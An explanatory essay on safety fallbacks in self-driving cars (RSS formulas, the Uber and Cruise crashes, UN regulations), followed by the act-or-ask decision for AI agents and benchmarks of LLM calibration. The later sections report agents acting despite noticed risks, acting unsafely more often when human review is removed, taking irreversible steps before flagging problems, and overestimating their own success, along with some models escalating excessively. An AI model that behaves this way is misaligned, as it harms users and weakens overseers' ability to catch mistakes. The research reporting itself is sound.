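In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye introduced a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They note that no car can rule out every collision, since a car surrounded by others cannot escape if one of them drives into it. They therefore designed RSS to ensure that the car does not cause a collision, and expressed the legal duty of care in mathematical form. They also wanted to avoid driving so defensive that it blocks traffic.

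*Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) gives the formula for the minimum distance behind another car:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here *v* is the speed of the following car, *u* is the speed of the car in front, and *ρ* is the response time. RSS assumes that the following car accelerates at no more than *a* during the response time and then brakes at *b* or harder, while the car in front brakes no harder than *B*. The formula adds the following car's braking distance to the distance it covers before braking, then subtracts the braking distance of the car in front.

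Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with illustrative values of 0.5 seconds for ρ, 2 m/s² for a, 4 m/s² for b and 8 m/s² for B. The minimum distance is

6.9 + 0.3 + 27.7 − 12.1 = 22.8 metres

This is close to the 20.8 metres that Regulation No. 157 requires at that speed. More than half of the distance comes from assuming that the car in front may brake twice as hard as the one behind. If both were certain to brake at 8 m/s², 9 metres would be enough.

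While the car keeps a safe distance, it can accelerate and brake freely within its limits. If the gap becomes too short, it must make what *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) calls a "proper response", a manoeuvre that the rules specify in advance. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that these responses can be harsh, which reduces comfort and fuel efficiency. RSS also has a formula for sideways distance, and treats a situation as dangerous only if both distances are too short, because otherwise every car in the next lane would trigger a response.

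A vehicle that assesses its own capabilities could update two of the values that engineers normally fix in advance, its guaranteed braking (b) and its response time (ρ). If worn brakes reduced b to 3 m/s², the minimum distance in the example would rise from 23 to 32 metres. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that run some of their driving software on remote computers. If a slow connection doubled ρ to one second, the distance would rise from 23 to 34 metres.

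A car could use its estimate of the outside risk to adjust B. On a clear road, where the car in front has little reason to brake hard, the following car might assume a maximum of 6 m/s² and keep a distance of 19 metres. If it sees a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, it could go back to 8 m/s² and would then be 4 metres too close. Slowing by less than 4 km/h would correct this, because the minimum distance falls quickly as the following car slows. But the car has to notice the pedestrian early enough to widen the gap. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² before then, and the following car responds no better than the formula assumes, it will hit the car in front at about 20 km/h.

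*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) proposes dividing the operating conditions into small regions and proving the car safe in each one separately, rather than using a single worst-case distance. The car then switches between sets of parameters that engineers have already checked, much as a conditional safety certificate switches between guarantees. This seems easier to defend than a continuously varying B, though the car still has to recognise which region it is in.

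Even correct parameters don't help with a hazard that the formula leaves out. *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (Wolf, 2024) describes a car that keeps a safe distance from the vehicle in front, which swerves at the last moment around a broken-down truck. With the values above, the following car would need 35 metres to stop for the truck, but it may have little more than the 23 metres it was keeping plus the length of the vehicle that swerved. A risk estimate that included the truck, or even a queue warning, could have slowed the car earlier.

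### Why restoring autonomy is harder

Suppose a car drives at up to 60 km/h when a risk score is below 0.50, and at up to 40 km/h when the score is higher. To stop the limit from switching back and forth, a designer can restore the higher speed only below a second threshold, here 0.35, or after a waiting time, here three consecutive readings below 0.50:

| Reading | Risk score | Limit with one threshold (km/h) | Limit with two thresholds (km/h) | Limit with a waiting time (km/h) |
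|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 9 | 0.38 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The single threshold changes the limit six times, and each of the other methods changes it twice. On a real road, the repeated changes would confuse the drivers behind. With the other methods, though, the car stays slow for a few readings after the risk has fallen.

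Besides noise, the restriction itself can cause switching, because slowing down usually reduces the risk. If the score falls from 0.52 to 0.40 because the car has slowed to 40 km/h, a restoring threshold of 0.45 would send it back to 60, where the score would rise to 0.52 again. To prevent this, the gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the effect of the restriction. Alternatively, the car can estimate what the risk would be at 60 km/h before it speeds up, but it has to rely on observations made at 40, and gentle driving at that speed reveals little about whether the tyres would hold in an emergency stop from 60.

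A designer can make a restriction triggered by a fault last until someone has dealt with the cause. Cruise defined its degraded states by "latched" failures. A latched fault normally stays on record until a reset, even if the faulty signal recovers. Cruise's cars with stricter driving limits received no new trips and had to return to the depot for repair. The company loses some trips this way when a fault is only momentary, but a sensor that works intermittently can't keep lifting the car's restrictions.

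### A delay before braking

A waiting time is much more dangerous when it delays a restriction. Uber built such a delay into the test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the design in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane.

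The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 70 km/h. Avoiding the pedestrian would have required harder braking than Uber allowed, which triggered "action suppression", a one-second delay in which the software withheld braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause the car to make extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. The operator could take over during the delay, but the car did not alert her when it began, and she was looking down at the time.

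Once that second was over, the software would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed, but only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

Uber also limited the car's braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when it detected the emergency. Braking at a constant 7 m/s² from there, it would have hit her at a little under 30 km/h, but with the limit on the rate of increase, it would still have hit her at about 56 km/h. Removing the delay alone would therefore have helped fairly little, unless the small slowdown had given her time to step clear.

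The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies worried that the two radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before the impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 variations, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and cut the impact speed below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfectly working sensors, so these results are probably optimistic.

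Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had run into the back of an Uber test car driving itself, although the NTSB doesn't say how often needless braking was the cause. But the car could have braked moderately while it checked the hazard. One second of braking at 3 m/s² reduces the speed by 11 km/h, and the car can release the brakes if it finds no hazard. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's movement history when it reclassifies the object, and to brake as hard as allowed even when it can't avoid the collision. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and inadequate safety procedures at Uber as a contributing factor.

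### When stopping is not safe

Braking can also create danger. Wolf describes an off-road vehicle that detects an obstacle while climbing a slope. It slows down to avoid a collision, loses traction and begins to slide, and may then roll over. Hitting the obstacle might be better, and Wolf says expert drivers sometimes choose to do so. A system that always treats lower speed as lower risk would miss this danger.

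After a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, it faced a different choice, between staying where it had stopped and pulling over. A human-driven Nissan in the next lane had first hit her at about 35 km/h and thrown her in front of the robotaxi. In a reconstruction for the investigation that Cruise filed, the engineering firm Exponent found that the robotaxi began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at 30 km/h. To avoid her, it would have had to begin braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, when she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

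The car stopped about 1.8 seconds after the first contact. Its software's next response depended on the type of object the car had hit, the side of the car that had hit it and the severity of the collision. Just before the impact, the lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, had detected only the woman's raised leg. The software estimated her position incorrectly and classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore tried to pull over instead of making the emergency stop it would have made after a frontal impact.

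The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the software concluded otherwise because a lane edge was mislabelled in its map. The car set off again and dragged the woman underneath it about 6 metres, reaching 12 km/h. According to notes from Cruise's own interviews, one remote assistant saw the car when it "was already pulling over to the side". It came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the first contact. The software hadn't detected that someone was under the car, but it had registered that the left rear wheel was turning differently from the others. It treated this as a fault and entered a degraded state that called for an immediate stop.

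The car therefore started the manoeuvre because it misjudged the situation outside, and ended it because of its assessment of its own condition. This was fortunate, but a trapped person won't always affect a car's wheels. Cruise had guarded against one likely error by treating every object other than a vehicle or large object as a vulnerable road user, so the software's trouble recognising the woman as a pedestrian made no difference. It evidently had no equally effective protection against misjudging where the impact was. When the location is in doubt, staying put is the better default, because blocking a lane for a while does much less harm than driving over someone. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

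Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units of its driving software and includes an update that would have kept the car stationary. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles by then. If collisions occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in five million miles is between 5% and 39%, so Cruise could easily have driven that far without discovering that its minimal-risk manoeuvre was dangerous.

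### What the rules require

Regulation No. 157 has been in force since January 2021 and, according to the United Nations treaty record, has 57 parties. It originally limited automated lane keeping to 60 km/h, but amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. The system must check itself continuously for failures and confirm how far its sensors can detect objects. When it meets conditions it can't handle, or reaches the end of the motorway, it must issue a transition demand. If the driver does not take over in time, it must carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Above 60 km/h, it must be able to change lanes during that manoeuvre.

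The regulation also addresses some of the problems in the Uber and Cruise cases, although it would not have applied to either car because both were on city streets. If avoiding a collision would take braking of 5 m/s² or more, the system can perform an emergency manoeuvre to avoid the collision or make it less severe. After a collision that a careful human driver would notice, the system must respond as national traffic rules require, for example by stopping.

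As of December 2026, wider rules for driverless vehicles are close to taking effect but not yet in force. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted them on 24 June, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The United Nations (2026) formally notified countries of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, which began a six-month period for objections. The regulation will enter into force when that period ends in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object.

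According to the meeting records collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the new regulation relies less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and monitoring after release. This gives manufacturers more freedom to use run-time risk estimates, but much depends on how well regulators can judge the safety case. The United States is still preparing guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the US road-safety regulator opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 that runs until July 2027 and lists remote assistance and behaviour after a crash among the possible topics.

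The draft requires manufacturers to report when a vehicle fails to reach a "mitigated risk condition", its term for the safer state at the end of a fallback manoeuvre. In an April 2026 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering standards body SAE pointed out that the text did not require a report if the vehicle reached that condition but stopped in an unsafe place, or if conflicts with other road users arose on the way. A collision might still have to be reported under other rules.

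## When should an agent act, when should it ask, and do language models get it right?

Suppose an agent can either take an action itself or ask a person who is always available and always right. Asking costs c, which is mainly the person's time. A wrong action costs w, and a correct one costs nothing. If the agent is right with probability q, acting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × w. Acting is at least as cheap as asking when this is no more than c, which means

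q ≥ 1 − c/w

If an error is 4 times as bad as asking, the threshold for acting is 75% confidence. The threshold rises to 95% if an error is 20 times as bad, and to 98% if it is 50 times as bad. An agent exactly at the threshold makes one mistake for every 4, 20 or 50 questions it avoids asking.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that only this threshold minimises the expected loss, as long as the agent's probabilities are accurate. Chow derived a version of the rule in 1970 for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a classifier for which declining to answer is a fifth as bad as making an error. It should answer only if its probability of being correct is above 80%, so it should answer at 88% just as it would at 96%. An agent's estimate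 likewise only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

The harm w is what remains after people have prevented or undone what they can, so a backup lowers the threshold. Say an agent is 97% sure that nobody needs a file, and asking takes a minute of someone's time. If a wrong deletion would destroy 50 minutes of work, the threshold is 98% and the agent should ask. If a backup would cut the loss to five minutes, the threshold is 80% and the agent can delete the file.

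### The cost of a wrong estimate

An agent has to apply the rule to its own estimate of q, which may be wrong. Suppose asking carries a loss of 1 and an error carries a loss of 20. An agent that is right 90% of the time but estimates 98% will act, with an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, twice the loss from asking. The opposite mistake is less harmful here. An agent that is right 98% of the time but estimates 90% will ask, with a loss of 1, when acting would have had an expected loss of 0.02 × 20 = 0.4.

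More generally, overconfidence can do almost as much harm as the error it leads to, while the worst result of underconfidence is an unnecessary question. This is a good reason to lean towards asking when the stakes are high and nobody has checked the agent's calibration.

An agent also needs to distinguish the tasks it does reliably from those it doesn't, even if its estimates are well calibrated on average. Suppose it would get 90 of 100 tasks right, and a mistake is 20 times as bad as asking a question. If it estimates 90% for every task, its calibration is perfect, but it has to ask about all of them, for a total loss of 100, counting each question as 1. If it can instead tell that it is 99% reliable on 80 of the tasks and 54% reliable on the other 20, it can do the first group alone, for an expected loss of 16, and ask about the second, for a loss of 20. The total falls to 36, although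 the agent is no better at the tasks.

While working on a task, an agent can also reconsider whether to hand it over. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats this decision as an optimal-stopping problem, in which the agent keeps updating its estimate of whether it will eventually succeed. It hands over the task when it expects continuing to cost more than handing over, and the threshold can change as the task goes on. Shaikh proves that the calibration of the success estimate controls how much the agent overspends. On this analysis, improving the estimate is more valuable than building a more sophisticated system for choosing which model gets the task.

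### Relaxing the assumptions

People make mistakes, so asking does not remove all the risk. If the person is right only 97% of the time, the threshold at a ratio of 20 falls from 95% to 92%.

The penalty for asking a question also varies. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a penalty for declining that differs from case to case. A question might carry a penalty of 1 while the user is at the keyboard and 5 at night, when the work would stall until morning. If the penalty for an error is 20, the confidence an agent needs to act without asking is 95% during the day and 75% at night.

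The cost of an error is often the hardest number to obtain. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that practitioners usually don't know it and can't know the exact probabilities either. An agent that assumes an error costs 10 when it costs 20 will use a threshold of 90% instead of 95%. It then makes the same decisions as an agent that knows the cost but overestimates its reliability by five percentage points.

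### When nobody answers

The rule also assumes an immediate answer. In 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California discovered how much this matters when they began using software assistants called Friday. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes the project. "Adjustable autonomy" is the field's name for systems that vary how much they decide alone. Each Friday tracked its user's location and decided, among other things, whether to tell colleagues that the user would be late to a meeting.

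The first version learned from its user's past answers what the user would want, and when the user wanted Friday to decide alone. When it had learned to ask, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers therefore added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted on its own judgement. This led to some memorable mistakes:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
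- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give.

In two of these cases, Friday recognised that it should ask, then acted anyway because nobody replied. Getting no reply doesn't improve an agent's judgement, so if an agent needs a time limit on waiting, the action it takes afterwards should do little harm if it is wrong.

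Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a planned sequence. In their notation, H(5)A means the human has control for five minutes and then the agent decides. A sequence can also include an action D, which gains time by changing the arrangements, for example by postponing a meeting by 15 minutes. The value of a sequence depends on how good each party's decision would be, how likely the human is to reply at each moment, and how fast the harm from waiting grows.

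A made-up example shows why D is useful. The agent is 90% reliable, asking costs 1 and an error costs 20, so acting at once has an expected cost of 2. Each minute of waiting costs 0.2. The user replies within five minutes in 70% of cases, after two minutes on average, for a cost of 1.4. Otherwise the agent waits the full five minutes and then acts, for a cost of 4. H(5)A therefore costs

0.7 × 1.4 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.18

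which is slightly worse than not asking. But suppose the agent can first announce a short postponement, which costs 0.3, stops the cost of waiting and gives the user time to reply in 95% of cases. The expected cost is then 1 + 0.3 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.4, and the question is worthwhile.

The researchers' model gives similar results. For a small meeting where the user had an active role and was still in the office, it assigned a value of 14.8 to acting immediately, 41.9 to asking first and then acting, and −277 to waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting where the user had a passive role and was away from the department, asking first was worth no more than acting immediately.

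The second version of Friday calculated in advance the best action for each of 2,800 situations per meeting. It effectively ruled out a fourth postponement. Users could add fixed rules, such as never moving a meeting to lunchtime or always asking in certain circumstances. Ten people used the system over seven months, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, Friday decided at least half of the postponements itself. It never repeated the earlier mistakes, and most of its remaining errors were questions it asked a few minutes too soon. The evidence is informal, since the developers were among the users and did not run the two versions side by side. Some users started arriving early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

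When Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty for rescheduling in their model, Friday asked most often at intermediate values. If the penalty was small, a mistake hardly mattered, and if it was very large, Friday could safely decide against rescheduling. Asking also rose and then fell as they increased the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting. But at the highest values of this penalty, Friday acted alone even though its decisions were poor, because waiting for a better decision would have been worse, as it would be for a car two seconds from a collision.

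### A guarantee that doesn't depend on calibration

A robot can follow a useful rule for when to ask for help even if its probabilities are badly calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that measures how a model's confidence has related to the right answer in past cases. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model proposes up to four actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to each option.

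To decide when the robot should ask, the researchers collected 400 example situations and labelled the right action in each. They scored each situation as 1 minus the probability the model had given the right action, so a high score means the right action had looked unlikely. For a target of 85%, they would sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 341st. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, both options remain, so the robot asks. If only one remained, it would act.

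The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 401 scores. The chance that it is among the lowest 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%, and in that case the robot keeps the right action as an option. A person who answers correctly can then pick it out. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter setting so that, with 99% confidence, the target holds for the particular 400 examples collected.

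The system does not need accurate probabilities from the model to reach its target, but it asks for help more often when they are poor. When the researchers substituted GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E regardless of their content, the system still reached its 85% target but needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the original model.

The robot often asks for help, even with the better model. In one experiment, a real robot arm sorted toy food over several steps, with a target success rate of 75%. Its plans were right in 76% of trials, compared with 41% without help. It asked for help at 58% of the steps. The main alternative, which added up the model's uncorrected probabilities, asked at 72% of the steps to reach the same success rate. The reduction is worthwhile, but the robot still asked for help in 92% of the trials, so it rarely finished the job alone.

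The guarantee also does not ensure that the robot completes the task, because the method assumes that the robot sees the objects correctly and can carry out its plan. In the kitchen experiment, 87% of the plans were right, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. *LBAP* (2024) tries to narrow this gap by combining the model's confidence with an estimate of whether the robot can perform the action.

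More importantly for dangerous actions, the 85% is an average over all tasks. If a tenth of the tasks involve heat, a robot could fail all of them and still reach 85% by doing well enough on the rest. Its mistakes could also be concentrated among the tasks it does alone. If it asks about two-thirds of tasks and its plans fail in 15% overall, up to 45% of its unaided plans could be wrong. To apply the act-or-ask rule, an agent needs to know how reliable the particular action is, and conformal prediction does not tell it that.

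Software agents are harder still, since what an agent sees at one step depends on what it did before. Ren and colleagues handle tasks with several steps by scoring each calibration run by the lowest probability the model gave to a right action at any step. This works if the calibration runs come from the same distribution as the robot's later tasks. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), standard conformal methods do not directly cover runs that depend fully on their own history. Good calibration at each step also doesn't guarantee good calibration for the whole run. If each of ten steps is 95% reliable, the chance of a flawless run is about 60% when errors are independent, but 95% when they all fall in the same runs.

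### Each model has its own threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether eight language models follow the act-or-ask rule when no robot or guarantee is involved. The models came from Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's GPT-5, Meta's Llama and Mistral's model families. They had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would prefer. The researchers had records of what people did in each case. They also gave the models moral dilemmas, and the models passed most of those decisions to a person.

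Each test had two turns. In the first, the model received a case and made a prediction. In the second, it saw that prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. Each case came with a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers compared cases with different hints to see how reliable a prediction had to be before the model would act on it. They fitted a straight line to the results and defined a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

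The table adds the cost ratio at which each threshold would be the right one, which follows from turning the formula round:

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
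| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were certain to be right. The straight line is a crude summary, since some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose. But the differences between models are large, and neither size nor family explains them. The smaller GPT-5 model is far more cautious than the larger one, while in the Qwen family the larger model is more cautious.

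None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the researchers had not yet told the models how bad an error would be. But a company that replaces only its agent's model may also change how much risk the agent takes, without noticing.

To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hints. If a model then escalated as often as it had with a hint of 90%, they took 90% as its estimate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. The method is indirect, and a model might escalate less simply because no number in the prompt draws attention to possible errors.

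A model's average estimate of its own accuracy can be close to correct even when its estimates for particular tasks are far off. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average and achieved 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments. An agent with these errors would ask needlessly about loans and make mistakes on toxic comments when it should have asked.

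### Teaching the rule

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes the right threshold 75%. They also let the models reason at greater length before answering. This is how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating, with the hints restored:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost information, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
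| Cost information only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither reasoning nor being given the cost ratio helped Qwen much alone. Reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, so it acted too often. With both, it could reason about what the cost ratio implied. GPT-5-mini gained 11 percentage points from the cost ratio alone, perhaps because its reasoning can be reduced but not turned off.

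Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked solutions that show how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. After training on three of the datasets and six cost ratios from 2 to 50, the model chose correctly in 100% of cases in nearly every test, and its lowest score was 98.3%. It also scored 100% on the film data, which the researchers had left out of training.

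This success depends on the hint. When the researchers removed it, the model made up an accuracy figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. Its score fell to about 84%. Even that score overstates the model's ability, because a made-up estimate often leads to the right decision when the cost ratio is extreme. At a ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, so the model escalates whether it estimates 75% or 85%. At a ratio of 4, where the estimate matters, the score fell to between 48% and 68%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

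So the model learned to apply the threshold but not to estimate its own reliability. A deployed agent rarely receives a reliable estimate of the chance that its next command is right. When it does, for instance from records of thousands of similar refunds, ordinary code could do the arithmetic without any fine-tuning. The experiment's decisions were also simpler than an agent's, since each had two options and a known, fixed penalty.

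### Asking models how sure they are

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their probability of success before attempting each of 1,140 programming tasks. Every model they tested was overconfident, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell from one model to the next.

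In a second experiment, each model was offered nine programming contracts, one at a time, and could accept or decline each one. A success earned a dollar and a failure cost a dollar, so a model should accept whenever its chance of success is above 50%. The researchers chose the contracts so that a model could complete half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

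The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. This conflicts less with the threshold experiments than it may seem to, because Barkan and colleagues told their models the gains and losses, whereas DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju at first left theirs to guess the losses. Some models learned from failure. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose, although it had not become better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many offers and made almost no profit.

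Barkan and colleagues gave ten models a set of software repairs and asked them to re-estimate their chances of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The researchers had expected the models to judge their chances better partway through a task. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others. This is a problem for schemes like Shaikh's, which use the running estimate to decide when to ask for help.

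*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports the same problem in later coding agents. Three of them succeeded on 35%, 27% and 22% of their tasks, and all three overestimated their success. In one example, the estimated chance of success was 72% before the agent had written any code. It rose to 78% when another agent checked progress midway and found the diagnosis correct. Finding a plausible fix may raise an agent's confidence whether or not the fix works.

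### From noticing a risk to acting on it

An agent can also notice that something is wrong and carry on. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks in simulated workplaces. One task in each pair contains a single change, such as a required tool failing or two records contradicting each other, that means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent scores only if it completes the original task and holds back on the changed one, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

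The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete but only 59.1% of those they should not. Some noticed a problem only after acting. For example, seven cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the warning sign appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received it in a tool's output.

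Under the act-or-ask rule, agents should hold back more readily when an action changes something than when they are only writing a report. Liu and colleagues found no such difference, with models holding back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved changes and 61.8% of those that did not. The comparison is rough, because a misleading report can do more damage than a trivial edit. Still, if the models adjusted their threshold to the stakes, the rate should have been at least somewhat higher for tasks that involved changes across 263 pairs.

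*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, September 2026) tests separately whether a model notices a risk and whether it acts on it. The researchers cut off 157 records of agents at work just before a critical decision and had 20 models write the next thought and action. They also changed one aspect of the risk at a time, which gave 1,249 cases in total. In one example, a user wants a computer to shut down at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in the original case and an intensive-care monitor in the altered one.

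A panel of language models graded each of the agent's written thoughts on four levels, from treating the request as routine to predicting a specific harm. It separately graded what the agent did and whether that was safe. Models that expressed concern generally acted more safely, and in the most common kind of unsafe action, the agent missed the risk and did as the user asked. But when one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had just described the harm that would follow, about half its actions were still unsafe. The grades for whether an agent noticed the risk are the weakest part of the test, since human graders often disagreed about them too. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what determines its action.

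The results for actions are firmer. They depended heavily on whether the agent could do what the user wanted without causing the harm:

| Unsafe actions | Safe way to do the task | No safe way |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models | 5–7% | 27–40% |
| Other general open-weight models | 12–22% | 58–83% |

Models are thus fairly good at choosing a safe method when there is one, and much worse at stopping when there isn't. The leading models rarely refused when a safe method existed, so blanket refusal does not explain their low rates. When there was no safe method, they most often suggested an alternative. The choice between acting and asking leaves out this option, which is often better than either.

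Removing oversight had the most striking effect. When Shang and colleagues removed the chance for someone to review the action first, 45 of the 86 cases that models had handled safely (52%) became unsafe. Increasing the number of people or things affected made only 18% of safe cases unsafe. Some cases would have changed on a second run anyway, but the gap between the two figures suggests that chance is not the main explanation.

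In one of the oversight cases, models at first held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company, but sent it once the user had approved the sharing in advance and become unavailable. The advance approval arguably makes sending the data more reasonable. The user's absence, however, lowers the threshold for acting because asking takes longer, and raises it because nobody can catch a mistake any more. Suppose a reviewer stops four out of five harmful actions, so that an error causes an average loss of 20 with review and 100 without it. If waiting for the user to return raises the loss from asking from 1 to 5, the threshold is 95% in both situations. The user's absence is therefore not in itself a reason for an agent to act more freely.

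AURA-Eval tests a single decision rather than a whole task, so it can't show whether an agent would correct itself a step later. The panel's safety verdicts matched human graders' verdicts on 79% of the 84 actions used to check them. That level of agreement is enough to establish the large differences between groups of models, but not to rank models whose scores are a few points apart.

### How often a deployed agent asks

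Anthropic's February 2026 usage study found that Claude Code asks more often on complex tasks. Across 500,000 sessions, users also interrupted it more often as complexity increased, but interruptions rose more slowly than Claude's questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asks more than twice as often as users interrupt, according to a summary of the study reposted by the investment professionals' body CFA UK. Claude asks partly because Anthropic trains it in ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of making assumptions.

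Only some of these stops have much to do with risk. In 35% of them, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches, in 12% it needed a password or other access to continue, and in 11% it sought approval before an action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and in at least some of those cases Claude presumably should have asked. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons, and warns that Claude may also ask unnecessary questions.

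The comparison with interruptions can't show whether Claude asks at the right moments. A user who isn't watching won't interrupt, so a low interruption rate may mean that Claude made few mistakes or that nobody saw them. Complexity is also a poor measure of the stakes, since deleting a shared database takes one short command.

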